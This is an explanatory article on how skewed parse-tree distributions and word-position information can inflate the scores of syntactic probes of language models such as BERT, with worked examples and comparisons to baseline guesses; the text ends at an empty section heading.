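# Statistical confounds in parse-tree probing: how skewed tree shapes raise probe scores without syntax

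## Parse trees, probes and how probes are scored

A parse tree is a diagram of a sentence's grammatical structure. A syntactic probe is a small model that researchers train to predict parse trees from a language model's internal vectors. If the predictions are good, researchers usually conclude that the language model has learned syntax. In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, Hewitt and Manning (2019) trained such a probe on the language model BERT-large. They tested it on newspaper sentences from the Penn Treebank, a treebank being a collection of sentences that annotators have labeled with parse trees. The probe recovered 82.5% of the grammatical links between words, while a guess that ignores the words and links each one to the next recovered 48.9%. They also measured the correlation between predicted and true distances in the tree, which was 0.86 for the probe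 and 0.58 for the guess.

The gap can be narrower. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (Hall Maudslay and Cotterell, 2021) compared BERT with a slightly better informed guess, a typical tree for each sentence length, on a different English treebank. BERT beat this guess by only 0.078 on the correlation measure.

### One sentence, two trees

Linguists draw parse trees in two main ways, and the sentence "I prefer a morning flight" will do for both.

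A dependency tree consists only of links between words. Each link runs from a head, the central word of a grouping, to a dependent that modifies or completes it (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, *Dependency Parsing*). One word, the root, has no head, and every other word has exactly one, so a sentence of n words has n − 1 links. In "I prefer a morning flight", the root is "prefer". Its dependents are "I" (the subject) and "flight" (the object), and the dependents of "flight" are "a" and "morning". Most syntactic probes drop the directions and labels, which leaves a plain tree with four links: I–prefer, prefer–flight, a–flight and morning–flight.

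The tree distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. It can differ a good deal from linear distance, which is how many positions apart the words are in the sentence. "Prefer" and "flight" are three positions apart, but a single link joins them, so their tree distance is 1. "A" and "morning" are adjacent, but the path between them goes through "flight", so their tree distance is 2.

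A constituency tree groups words into nested phrases instead. In a companion chapter, *Context-Free Grammars and Constituency Parsing* (2026), Jurafsky and Martin analyze this sentence as [I [prefer [a [morning flight]]]]. Every phrase splits into its first word and the rest, a shape linguists call right-branching. Anyone who knows that English usually branches right could produce this bracketing without understanding the sentence.

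### Word vectors and probes

A language model represents each word, or piece of a word, as a long list of numbers called a vector. BERT-large uses 1,024 numbers per word and revises them through 24 layers. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works in transformers, the type of network behind almost all current language models. Every module in the network reads from a word's running vector and adds something back into it. The attention modules also bring in information from the other words. By the middle layers, the vector for "flight" depends on the sentence around it, so one would look there for evidence that the model represents "flight" as the object of "prefer".

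The vectors also contain simpler information, such as each word's position in the sentence. BERT adds a learned position vector to each word's vector at the start so that the network can distinguish the third word from the fourth, and a probe has access to this information too.

There is no sharp line between a probe and an ordinary parser. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) attributes the difference mainly to the researcher's goal. A parser is meant to parse as well as possible, while a probe is meant to show what is already readily available in the vectors. Researchers keep probes small because they worry that a large enough model with enough training data could learn to parse from almost any informative input, in which case its success would reveal little about the vectors.

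### The structural probe, step by step

Hewitt and Manning's structural probe is still the standard design. In 2026, Vigneaux and colleagues ran it on five models, from BERT-base up to the six-billion-parameter GPT-J.

Run a sentence through the language model and take the vectors from one layer, h_1 to h_n, one per word. Multiply each by a matrix B, which maps it into a space of k dimensions. B is the whole probe; it has no other parameters. Hewitt and Manning found that raising k beyond 64 or 128 brought no further gain, and with k = 64 and BERT-base's 768-number vectors, B contains 49,152 numbers. For each pair of words, the predicted tree distance is the squared distance between their mapped vectors:

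‖B(h_i − h_j)‖²

Training adjusts B so that these predictions approach the true tree distances d_T(i, j) in a treebank. The quantity to minimise is

Σ_s (1/|s|²) Σ_{i,j} | d_T(i, j) − ‖B(h_i − h_j)‖² |

where s runs over the training sentences and |s| is the number of words in s. Dividing by |s|² keeps long sentences, which have far more word pairs, from dominating.

Hewitt and Manning report that squaring the distance worked better, and the example sentence suggests a reason. "Flight" has links to three words, "prefer", "a" and "morning", each at tree distance 1 from it and at tree distance 2 from one another. No arrangement of points gives these values with ordinary distances, because two words at distance 1 from "flight" are 2 apart only if they sit on opposite sides of it, and a third word cannot be opposite both. Squared distances match the tree if the three words lie at distance 1 from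 "flight" and at right angles to each other as seen from it. By Pythagoras, the squared distance between any two of them is then 1 + 1 = 2.

The last step turns the table of predicted distances into a tree. Standard algorithms quickly find the minimum spanning tree, which is the set of links that connects all the words without a loop and has the smallest total distance. If the predicted distances are exactly right, this is the true tree.

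B will keep whatever directions in the vectors help predict tree distance, whether or not they encode syntax. Position is one of them, since words that are close together in a sentence tend to be close in the tree. If B kept only a direction along which the words lie in order, the minimum spanning tree would be the chain that links each word to the next. Hewitt and Manning introduce this chain as a baseline and acknowledge that a model that encodes word positions should be able to match it.

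Hall Maudslay and colleagues proposed a variant that later work calls the perceptron probe. It uses the same matrix B and distance function but trains on the resulting tree. At each step it finds the minimum spanning tree under the current distances. The loss is the total predicted length of the true links minus that of the links in the spanning tree, so it is zero when the two trees coincide. This is a looser requirement than the structural probe's, because the perceptron probe only has to place linked words near each other and the rest far apart, rather than get the distances between all pairs of words roughly right.

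### Three scores

The most common score is the undirected unlabelled attachment score (UUAS), which is the share of true links that the predicted tree contains. On "I prefer a morning flight" the chain predicts I–prefer, prefer–a, a–morning and morning–flight. Only the first and last are true links, so its UUAS is 2/4, or 50%, close to what the chain gets on the Penn Treebank as a whole. Hewitt and Manning leave out punctuation, as is usual. Vigneaux and colleagues divide the number of correct links in the whole test set by the number of true links, so every link has the same weight. Many easy links can therefore hide failures on a few hard ones, a point Hall Maudslay and Cotterell make about single-number scores in general.

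DSpr, short for distance Spearman, uses all pairs of words, not just linked ones. For each word, it is the correlation between two rankings of the other words, one by true tree distance and one by predicted distance. In the example, the true distances from "morning" to "I", "prefer", "a" and "flight" are 3, 2, 2 and 1. The chain's are 3, 2, 1 and 1, which gives a correlation of 0.83. For "prefer", the correlation is only −0.24 because the chain puts "flight" furthest away. The average over the five words is 0.34. Hewitt and Manning average these correlations over all sentences of a given length, and then over the lengths from 5 to 50, so each length has equal weight regardless of how many sentences it has.

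The choice between the two scores can reverse a result. On a multilingual version of BERT, Hall Maudslay and colleagues found that the perceptron probe beat the structural probe on UUAS in seven of nine languages, by 11.1 points in English, but the structural probe won on DSpr in all nine. Each probe does best on the score closest to its own training objective, so a claim like "BERT encodes this much syntax" depends on how syntax is measured. Hall Maudslay and colleagues tentatively recommend UUAS, partly because researchers understand it better.

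The usual score for constituency trees is bracket F1, which compares the phrases in the predicted tree with those in the true tree. Precision (P) is the share of predicted phrases that are correct, recall (R) is the share of true phrases that the prediction contains, and F1 is their harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R). If only phrases of two or more words count, a right-branching guess at the example sentence gets all four phrases and scores 100%. The Penn Treebank's flatter annotation would leave "a morning flight" as one phrase with no "morning flight" inside it. The same guess has a precision of 3/4 and a recall of 3/3 against that tree, for an F1 of 86%. A left-branching guess, [[[[I prefer] a] morning] flight], would match only the phrase that covers the whole sentence, which every tree contains.

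### From a good score to a claim about syntax

The inference at issue is that if a probe succeeds, the model encodes syntax. Hewitt and Manning drew a version of this inference when they concluded that "entire syntax trees are embedded implicitly in deep models' vector geometry". They based their conclusion on the gap between the trained models and a set of baselines, not on the raw score. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell complain that papers citing such work often omit this qualification.

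The inference is still in use. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) reports 13 probes on the English Web Treebank (EWT), a collection of annotated online text, with peak DSpr between 0.65 and 0.76 and peak UUAS between 0.56 and 0.67, and takes this to indicate "substantial recovery of dependency structure". The bottom of those ranges is not very far above the chain's 0.58 and 48.9% on the Penn Treebank, though the two treebanks differ in their texts and annotation, so the comparison is only a rough one. (The paper's main results compare conditions within a single probe and do not depend on the overall level.)

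Skewed tree shapes are less of a problem when comparing models. *Gated Tree Cross-Attention for Checkpoint-Compatible Syntax Injection in Decoder-Only LLMs* (2026) adds parse information to two language models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, and treats the resulting rise in UUAS as evidence that their internal geometry has become more syntactic. It tests all the variants on the same 3,000 trees, so a guess that ignores the words would get the same score for every variant. The rise could still occur because word position has become easier to read from the vectors, and UUAS alone would not reveal this.

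Guessing a tree without seeing the words is so effective because of the tree distribution, which is how often each possible tree occurs among sentences of a given length. The confound is the accuracy a probe can get from this distribution alone, by predicting the trees or links that are common at a given length regardless of the words. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell, who named the problem, pointed out that five words allow only 125 undirected, unlabelled trees, that some of these are far more common than others, and that a probe might well exploit such "statistical confounds". Their evidence was the high score of the baselines that ignore words. They did not try to measure how much of BERT's own score arises this way.

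The skew pushes training towards a matrix B that favours neighbouring words, and it also raises that matrix's test score because the test sentences come from the same treebank. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2025) lists the training effect among the likely causes of errors in probes on Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large. The probes were more likely to link two words the closer together they stood. The same probes still did far better than a baseline built on linear distance, so the confound cannot fully explain their scores.

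### Two problems that are easy to mistake for this one

A probe can also score well by memorising words. For example, a part-of-speech probe can learn that "walk" is a verb without using any information from the language model about the word's role in the sentence (*Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, 2025). Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this by giving each word in the vocabulary an arbitrary label and training the same kind of probe to predict it. A probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3% accuracy on real parts of speech and 92.8% on the arbitrary labels, while a linear probe reached 97.2% and 71.2%. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, presents it as the way to put a probe's accuracy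 in context.

Selectivity does not detect the tree-distribution confound, and may even hide it. In Hewitt and Liang's arbitrary version of the parsing task, each word is randomly assigned to attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. A probe that had learned only to attach words to their neighbours would get many of the real links right and few of the arbitrary ones, so its selectivity would be high.

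Word meaning gives a probe another shortcut: it may link "dog" and "barked" because dogs bark, whatever the grammar of the sentence. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell, who were mainly concerned with this shortcut, tested for it by replacing many of the words in EWT sentences with invented ones. This lowered the scores of all the language models they probed. Their two guesses that ignore words scored exactly the same before and after, because the substitution left every tree unchanged.

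## How much of a tree can be guessed without reading the words

How accurate a guess can be without reading the words depends on how much more common some trees are than others and on how many links the common trees share. We start with the case of no skew, where every tree is equally likely.

### If every tree were equally likely

By Cayley's formula, n words can form n^(n−2) different undirected trees with unlabelled edges. That gives 125 trees for five words, 100 million for ten, and about 2.6 × 10^23 for twenty.

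A sentence of n words has n^(n−2) possible trees, because each tree has its own code of n − 2 numbers, each from 1 to n, and every such code belongs to some tree. To write the code, we number the words from 1 to n, find the lowest-numbered word that has only one link, write down the number of the word at the other end, and delete the first word along with its link. We repeat this until two words are left. For example, "The dog chased a cat" has the links 1–2, 2–3, 3–5 and 4–5, so we delete words 1, 2 and 3 in turn and get the code 2, 3, 5.

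The chance level takes one more step. A tree over n words has n − 1 links, and there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of words that could have one. If all trees are equally likely, no pair is special, so every pair has a link in the same share of trees:

(n − 1) / (n(n − 1)/2) = 2/n

In a sentence of n words, each link in a fixed guess is right with probability 2/n, so the guess's expected UUAS is also 2/n, which is 40% for five words and 10% for twenty. This is true of any guessed tree, so the chain does no better than a tree that links every word to the last one. On average, a fixed guess gets just under two links right per sentence, however long the sentence is.

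The chain scores 48.9% on the Penn Treebank, which is what chance would give for sentences of about four words if all trees were equally likely. The treebank's newspaper sentences are much longer, so their trees must be far from equally likely.

The possible trees are not equally likely in other languages either. Moscoso del Prado Martín (2026), in *A Data-free Universal Prior over Syntactic Structures*, compared the uniform distribution with a simple model of how trees grow. He used rooted trees, of which there are n^(n−1), or 625 for five words, since any word can be the root. In the growth model, words join the tree one at a time, and each new word attaches to an existing word with probability proportional to (k + 1)^α, where k is the existing word's number of dependents and α lies between 0 and 1. He did not fit the model to any language, but averaged over all values of α and all orders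 in which the words could have arrived. The model gives more probability to trees that can grow in many orders. With five words, a tree in which the root governs the other four can grow in 24 orders, while a tree that forms a single chain down from the root can grow in only one.

He took up to 500 trees from each of 138 languages. In every language and at every sentence length he examined, the growth model gave the real trees higher probabilities than the uniform distribution did. For trees drawn uniformly at random, the uniform distribution gave the higher probabilities. He acknowledges that annotation conventions could explain part of this result. Even if they do, the skew still matters for probing, because a probe trains and tests on the annotated trees. The growth model has no information about word order, so the skew it detects is in the tree shapes alone. The tendency of links to join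 neighbouring words is an additional regularity.

### The best guess from position alone

The typical tree that Hall Maudslay and Cotterell compared with BERT is the majority tree. To build it, they grouped the training sentences by length and counted, for each length, how many sentences had a link between each pair of positions. The majority tree for that length is the spanning tree with the largest total count. They found it by negating the counts and running Prim's algorithm, which finds minimum spanning trees. For sentences longer than 40 words, they had too little data to count and used the chain instead.

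No other position-only guess has a higher UUAS on the sentences that went into the counts. Let c(i, j) be the number of sentences, out of N sentences of length n, that have a link between positions i and j. If one guesses the same tree G for all of them, then

UUAS(G) = Σ_{(i,j) in G} c(i, j) / (N(n − 1))

The denominator is the same for every guess. Each link in G adds its own count to the numerator, regardless of which other links G contains. The best guess is therefore the tree with the largest total count, which is the majority tree by definition.

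Parsing researchers have long used the same argument to choose which tree a parser should output. The parser in *Approximation-Aware Dependency Parsing by Belief Propagation* (2015) computes a probability for each possible link in a sentence. Its loss is the number of missing links, so the tree with the lowest expected loss is the one with the largest sum of link probabilities. The majority tree is what such a parser would output if it knew only the sentence's length and how often each pair of positions is linked.

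The majority tree is the best guess for new sentences only to the extent that the counts also hold for them. The counts for long sentences are noisy, because a 40-word sentence has 780 pairs of positions and a treebank may have few sentences of exactly that length.

A small invented example shows how well this can work. The ten sentences below are of four types, in proportions not meant to match a real treebank. The parses follow Universal Dependencies, a multilingual annotation scheme that EWT also uses. Under this scheme, the root of "It was a long day" is "day", and "was" depends on it.

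| Sentence | How many | Links | Majority tree gets | Chain gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dog chased a cat | 4 | 1–2, 2–3, 3–5, 4–5 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Very old dogs bark loudly | 3 | 1–2, 2–3, 3–4, 4–5 | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| She gave him a book | 2 | 1–2, 2–3, 2–5, 4–5 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| It was a long day | 1 | 1–5, 2–5, 3–5, 4–5 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |

Link 4–5 occurs in all ten sentences, 1–2 and 2–3 in nine each, 3–5 in five, 3–4 and 2–5 in three each, and 1–5 in one. The majority tree consists of the three most frequent links plus 3–5, which joins the two pieces they form. It matches 10 + 9 + 9 + 5 = 33 of the 40 links, a UUAS of 82.5%. The chain matches 31, or 77.5%. If all 125 trees were equally likely, either guess would average 40%.

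Leaving out any one of the ten sentences and recounting gives the same majority tree, so its high score does not come from testing it on its own training data. On "I prefer a morning flight", which is not among the ten, the majority tree gets three of the four links and the chain gets two.

Entropy is the usual measure of how unpredictable a distribution is. For trees with probabilities p, it is −Σ p log₂ p. The example has an entropy of 1.85 bits, which is the uncertainty of a choice among about 3.6 equally likely trees. If all 125 trees were equally likely, the entropy would be log₂ 125 = 6.97 bits.

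Low entropy only partly explains the 82.5%. The majority tree is exactly right for just four of the ten sentences, but the other trees share most of its links, and UUAS gives credit for each shared link. A treebank with the same entropy but less overlap among its trees would be much harder to guess.

For the same reason, the majority tree need not be the most common tree. Suppose there were four sentences like "Very old dogs bark loudly", three like "The dog chased a cat", one like "She gave him a book" and two like "It was a long day". The chain would be the most common tree. But link 3–5 would occur in five sentences and link 3–4 in four, so the majority tree would still contain 3–5. It would match 31 links across the ten sentences, while the chain would match 30.

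The structural probe is trained on distances between all pairs of words rather than on link counts, but it can still arrive at the majority tree. Its loss is the absolute error, and predicting the median minimizes the total. In the original ten sentences, the median tree distance is 1 for the pairs 1–2, 2–3 and 4–5. For 3–5, any value from 1 to 2 is a median, because the distance is 1 in half the sentences and 2 in the other half. For every other pair, the median is 2 or 3. A probe that ignored the words but could set each distance freely would predict these medians, which favor no other tree over the majority tree.

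### How a linear probe can produce the chain

A structural probe can set distances only by multiplying the word vectors by a matrix B, so whether it can guess from position alone depends on what the vectors contain.

Suppose that some coordinates of each vector encode the word's position in the following way: for the i-th word, the first i of these coordinates are 1 and the rest are 0. In a five-word sentence the codes are 10000, 11000, 11100, 11110 and 11111. The codes for words 2 and 5 differ in three places, by 1 each time, so the squared distance between them is 3. In general,

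‖code(i) − code(j)‖² = |i − j|

If B keeps only these coordinates, the predicted tree distance between two words equals their linear distance. Neighbours are at distance 1 and all other pairs at 2 or more, so the minimum spanning tree is the chain. The first coordinate is 1 for every word and can be dropped, so the 64 dimensions Hewitt and Manning found sufficient would cover sentences of up to 65 words.

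*Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* (Coenen, Reif and colleagues, 2019) proves that any tree with n nodes fits exactly into n − 1 dimensions if squared distance stands for tree distance. The code above is a special case. The general construction puts the root at the origin and each other word one unit from its parent, in a direction at right angles to every direction already used. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distances then equal the tree distances, as they did for "flight" and the three words linked to it. Random directions in a space with many dimensions are close enough to right angles to give approximately correct distances, so a position code could be much messier than the one above and still work.

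The same construction works for the majority tree for five words. Word 3 is at the origin, words 2 and 5 are one step from it in different directions, word 1 is one step beyond word 2, and word 4 is one step beyond word 5. If the five position codes are linearly independent, some matrix B maps each code to its word's point.

Majority trees can differ from one sentence length to the next. The probe works on the difference between two word vectors, h_i − h_j. If the language model stores sentence length as a separate component that is the same for every word, that component cancels out, and the probe has to use one set of distances for sentences of all lengths. The chain meets this condition because it follows the same rule at every length. Distances that depend on sentence length would require vectors in which position and length interact, for example because they also encode how far a word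 is from the end. The majority tree may well therefore score higher than a linear probe could from position alone, while such a probe could easily reproduce the chain.

The most direct evidence of how well BERT-large's vectors encode position comes from Limisiewicz and Mareček (2020), in *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes*. They trained the same kind of probe on EWT sentences to predict linear distance instead of tree distance. The rank correlation between predicted and true distances was about 0.98 for linear distance and 0.84 for tree distance. Position was easiest to read in the lower layers, and tree distance in the middle-to-upper ones.

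Limisiewicz and Mareček also tested whether the two tasks use the same information. They split B into a rotation, which all tasks share, and a list of scaling factors for each task. Most of the factors shrink to zero in training, leaving only the dimensions the task requires. On layer 16, tree distance required 126 of the 1,024 dimensions and linear distance required 70, with 23 in common. They attribute the overlap to the fact that a link can often be inferred from the relative positions of words.

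The probes for tree distance and position share 23 dimensions, well above the nine or so that two random selections of the same size would share. In a control task with randomly generated trees, the probe needed 262 dimensions and shared 30 with the tree-distance probe, close to the 32 expected by chance. The tree-distance probe therefore seems to draw on position. But more than 80% of its dimensions are not position dimensions, and we can't tell from the count how many correct links each dimension accounts for.

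BERT's own position vectors look less orderly than the code above. *What Do Position Embeddings Learn?* (2020) used linear regression to predict each position's number, from 1 to 512, from the vector that a model assigns to it. The mean error was 1.03 positions for GPT-2, 6.06 for RoBERTa and 34.14 for BERT, and 34 positions is longer than most sentences. This does not contradict the 0.98, because the regression had to find a single direction that orders all 512 positions, whereas the probe can combine many directions and only has to compare words within a sentence.

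Many newer models have no position vectors. They use rotary encoding, which brings in the offset between two words only when the model computes the attention between them. Position still gets into the word vectors by other routes, so the shortcut remains available.

One route is causal attention, in which each word can attend only to itself and to earlier words, as in GPT-style models. Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025), in *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, point out that the outputs for neighbouring words are then mixtures of nearly the same inputs, so they tend to be similar. An idealised case shows how directly this leads to the chain. Suppose each output is the plain average of the vectors up to and including that word, and that these vectors all have length 1 and stand at right angles to one another. For i < j, the squared distance between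 outputs i and j then works out at

1/i − 1/j

The distance from word 2 to word 4 is 0.25, the sum of the distances from 2 to 3 (0.167) and from 3 to 4 (0.083). When distances add up along the sentence like this, their minimum spanning tree is always the chain that links each word to the next. The probe could produce this chain without learning anything, by leaving the vectors unchanged.

The same tendency appears with real attention, which is not a plain average. Zuo and colleagues built small transformers without any position encoding and trained them on tasks such as reversing a string of digits. For a given symbol and two earlier ones, they measured how often the nearer one had the more similar vector. Before the first attention layer, this happened about half the time, as expected by chance. After that layer, it happened between 80% and 95% of the time in the trained models and at least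 97% of the time in untrained ones. The percentages may not carry over to English sentences, since the inputs were strings of digits and symbols, but the untrained models show that the pattern requires no learning.

In *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026) found that models with rotary encoding also distinguish absolute positions in their attention patterns. They traced this partly to the causal mask and partly to the first token, which can attend only to itself and whose vector later tokens then attend to.

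Models in which every word can attend to every other cannot infer position from a causal mask. Lequeu, Barboule and Piwowarski (2026), in *Give it Space!*, trained four small models of this kind with different position encodings. The one with rotary encoding held little information about a word's place in the whole document. But in all four models, a linear probe could recover a word's place within its sentence, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, with an R² of roughly 0.7 in the middle layers. In a 20-word sentence, the typical error would be about three words, which is small enough to distinguish the beginning from the end but not to pick out a word's neighbours.

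One of the four models kept position in a separate part of each vector. Lequeu and colleagues found that a word's place in the sentence could still be read almost entirely from the part meant for meaning (in one middle layer, R² was 0.76 for that part and 0.06 for the position part). A researcher therefore could not remove the shortcut just by removing a model's position vectors.

### Labels and directions

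Hall Maudslay and Cotterell suggest that the skew would be harder to exploit if probes had to predict labelled, directed trees. Their reason is the number of possibilities. A five-word sentence has 125 undirected trees, 5 choices of root, which fixes all the directions, and 36 possible labels in Universal Dependencies for each of the 4 links:

5 × 125 × 36⁴ = 1,049,760,000

How hard a tree is to guess depends on how often each possible tree occurs. Even with a billion possible trees, guessing can still be easy if nearly all of them never occur. In the ten invented sentences, each of the four trees has exactly one set of directions and labels, so adding these leaves four trees in the same proportions as before. The entropy is still 1.85 bits, and the best guess at the whole tree is still right four times in ten.

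The score for individual links does change, however. Attachment scores are sums over links whether or not labels count, as *Efficient Computation of Expectations under Spanning Tree Distributions* (2020) explains, so the earlier argument for the majority tree still applies. To find this tree, we count each combination of head, dependent and label separately and look for the directed tree with the largest total. This requires a different search algorithm, which *Distilling an Ensemble of Greedy Dependency Parsers into One MST Parser* (2016) describes as standard in parsing. The calculation for the ten sentences can be done by hand, but it is only an illustration because the sentences are invented.

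| What must match | Best position-only guess | If all trees were equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| Link | 33 of 40 (82.5%) | 40% |
| Link and direction | 27 of 40 (67.5%) | 20% |
| Link, direction and label | 18 of 40 (45%) | 0.6% |

For link 1–2, the losses come only from the label. The link occurs in nine sentences, always with word 2 as the head, so the direction can be guessed correctly every time. But word 1 is a determiner in four of them ("the dog"), an adverb in three ("very old") and a subject in two ("she gave"), and only one label can be guessed for all nine. For link 2–3, both the direction and the label cause losses. Word 3 is the head in seven of its nine sentences, and in those seven, word 2 is a subject in four and an adjective in three.

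Hall Maudslay and Cotterell's conclusion therefore holds in this example, though for a different reason from the one they give. Labels and directions help because they reduce the overlap between trees, since sentences that share a link often differ in its label or direction. This leaves a probe 55 points of room above the best position-only guess, up from 17.5 on plain links. The size of the space is a misleading guide because it makes the labelled task look far more exploitable. Compared with the score expected if all trees were equally likely, the best position-only guess is about twice as good on plain links and 81 times as good on labelled ones.

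In real treebanks, the same tree shape can be labelled in many ways. This should further lower the labelled score of a position-only guess, but we cannot tell by how much from ten hand-picked sentences.

Few structural probes use this. The design cannot represent labels, and Vigneaux and colleagues still trained theirs without them in 2026, using the labels only to sort the results afterwards. Directions are easier to add. Hewitt and Manning trained a second probe to predict each word's depth, which is its number of links from the root, and the shallower of two linked words is the head. On BERT-large this probe identified the root in 90.1% of Penn Treebank sentences, while the chain, whose root is the first word, was right in 2.9%. That comparison overstates the probe's advantage over guessing by position, because the first word of an English sentence is seldom the root and a better position-only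 guess is easy to find. The third word is the root in four of the ten invented sentences, and the first word is the root in none.

A labelled score would depend less on typical tree shapes but more on memorised words. "The" is nearly always the determiner of a noun somewhere to its right, so a probe that has memorised this can give the label and the direction without any information about the rest of the sentence. Controls like Hewitt and Liang's would therefore be more necessary.

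## How skewed real treebanks are, and what position-only guesses score

### The chain on newspaper text

The chain's UUAS is the share of true links that join adjacent words. Hewitt and Manning measured 48.9% on the Penn Treebank, so about half of the grammatical links in English newspaper text join adjacent words, not counting punctuation.

They scored the chain on four measures. The table compares its scores with those of BERT-large and the bottom layer of ELMo, an older language model. ELMo's bottom layer is the opposite kind of baseline from the chain, because its vectors depend only on how a word is spelled and contain no information about its position or the words around it.

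| Measure | Chain | ELMo, bottom layer | BERT-large, layer 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links found (UUAS) | 48.9% | 26.8% | 81.7% |
| Correlation with true distances (DSpr) | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.87 |
| Roots found | 2.9% | 54.3% | 90.1% |
| Correlation with true depths | 0.27 | 0.56 | 0.89 |

Position helps a lot with links. Spelling helps more with roots, because the root is usually the main verb and a probe can often identify a verb without using its position. Ferrer-i-Cancho and Arias (2025), in *Who is the root in a syntactic dependency structure?*, note that the root tends to come late in subject–object–verb languages, in the middle in subject–verb–object languages, and early in some others. The chain found only 2.9% of the roots because it always picks the first word, which is rarely the root in English. It would find many more in a language that puts the verb first.

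The depth correlation of 0.27 has a similar cause. The chain gives the first word a depth of 0, the second a depth of 1, and so on, so its score measures only how strongly true depth tends to increase through the sentence. In "I prefer a morning flight", the true depths are 1, 0, 2, 2 and 1, and their rank correlation with the chain's depths of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 is 0.37.

The two distance scores are hard to compare because their chance levels differ. For a sentence of n words, a guess with no information about the tree would have a DSpr of about 0 and a UUAS of 2/n. DSpr also gives the chain credit where its links are wrong, as long as words that are far apart in the sentence tend to be far apart in the tree.

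### The chain and the majority tree on web text

Hall Maudslay and Cotterell measured a DSpr of 0.584 for the chain on EWT. This is almost the same as on the Penn Treebank, even though EWT consists of online text and is annotated with Universal Dependencies instead of Stanford Dependencies.

The majority tree scores higher than the chain on EWT. BERT beat the majority tree by 0.078 there, and RoBERTa, a retrained version of BERT, beat it by 0.074. On the Penn Treebank, BERT-large beat the chain by 0.29. The chain scores the same on both treebanks, so only two things can explain the 0.21 difference between BERT's lead and BERT-large's. The majority tree is a better guess than the chain, and BERT's probe may have scored lower on EWT than on the Penn Treebank, which could be due to harder text or different training. Testing both baselines and the same probe on one treebank would show how much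 each contributes.

The majority tree could probably score higher still. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell had only 9,444 training sentences to divide among all sentence lengths, so they used the chain for sentences longer than 40 words. If they averaged DSpr as Hewitt and Manning did, giving equal weight to each length from 5 to 50, then the chain supplied the scores for 10 of the 46 lengths, more than a fifth of the average. Pooling sentences of similar length would have been a fairly easy way to get more data for each length.

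### Why links are short

The preference for short links is among the best-documented regularities in human language. Gerdes (2026), in *The Grammar Does the Work*, measured it in 122 languages, using up to 15,000 sentences for each. (An AI agent, Claude Opus 4.6, conceived the study, wrote the code and drafted the text under Gerdes's oversight.) The average distance between linked words ranged from 1.44 to 3.67 positions. Gerdes also shuffled the words of each sentence 20 times while keeping the links between them. The real distances averaged 41% of the shuffled ones and were shorter in every language.

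In the language with an average of 1.44, the chain must get at least 56% of the links right. Links between words that aren't neighbours have a length of at least 2, so if the share of neighbouring links is a, the average length is at least a + 2(1 − a) = 2 − a. For averages above 2, this argument gives no minimum, because a few long links can raise the average without changing how many neighbours are linked.

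Much of the shortness comes from grammatical words. Links to determiners, prepositions, auxiliaries and similar words made up a third of all links and had an average length of 1.71. Links between words with more content, such as a verb and its object, averaged 2.87. Links to grammatical words were shorter on average in all 122 languages. Determiners stood next to or very close to their noun in all the languages Gerdes examined in detail, whereas the average distance between subject and verb ranged from 1.8 in Finnish to more than 6 in Hindi, where the object usually comes between them. Gerdes concludes that grammar fixes the position of grammatical words, and that the pressure to keep sentences easy to process acts mainly on other words.

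The usual explanation for that pressure is that a listener has to hold a word in memory until the word it belongs with arrives, which is harder when the link is long. *Formal Constraints on Dependency Syntax* (Gómez-Rodríguez and Alemany-Puig, 2026), a review, also connects short links with memory limits.

### Why links seldom cross

Dependency links drawn as arcs above a sentence seldom cross. *Are crossing dependencies really scarce?* (2017) compared the number of crossings in treebanks with the number expected by chance. The average ratio was below 0.1% in Arabic, 1.8% in Czech and 5.6% in Dutch. Gómez-Rodríguez and Alemany-Puig argue that short links lead to few crossings because two short arcs have less opportunity to cross.

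The implication also runs the other way, and it is strong enough to account for the chain's score. Of the 125 undirected trees over five words, 55 have no crossings. Suppose that all 55 were equally likely. To count how many of them contain a particular link between neighbours, bend the sentence into a circle, which does not affect the crossings, and remove the link. This leaves two smaller trees without crossings, each over a run of consecutive words on the circle. There are 1, 1, 3 and 12 trees without crossings for one, two, three and four words, so the number of ways to choose the two parts is

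1 × 12 + 1 × 3 + 3 × 1 + 12 × 1 = 30

Each link in the chain would therefore be right with probability 30/55, or 54.5%, compared with 40% if all 125 trees were equally likely. For n words, the same method gives the chain an expected UUAS of

(4n − 2) / (9n − 12)

The expected score is 49% for ten words and 46% for twenty, and it never falls below 44%. If crossings were allowed, the expected scores would be 20% for ten words and 10% for twenty.

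The Penn Treebank's 48.9% is in this range, so a ban on crossings would be enough to produce a score like the chain's in English, without a separate preference for short links. But only one number matches, and real trees are not a uniform sample of the trees without crossings. Gerdes's comparison cannot separate the two tendencies either, because shuffling a sentence creates both crossings and long links. The cause matters little for a probe, since both tendencies raise the score for linking neighbours.

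Some languages and kinds of writing allow many more crossings than English. Gómez-Rodríguez and Alemany-Puig report that crossings and similar discontinuities are very common in German treebanks. They also report that almost 75% of the sentences in one Ancient Greek treebank containing poetry are non-projective, meaning that some word and everything that depends on it do not form a continuous stretch. They suspect that crossings are scarce elsewhere partly because some linguists prefer trees without crossings and design their annotation schemes to avoid them.

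### How the skew varies

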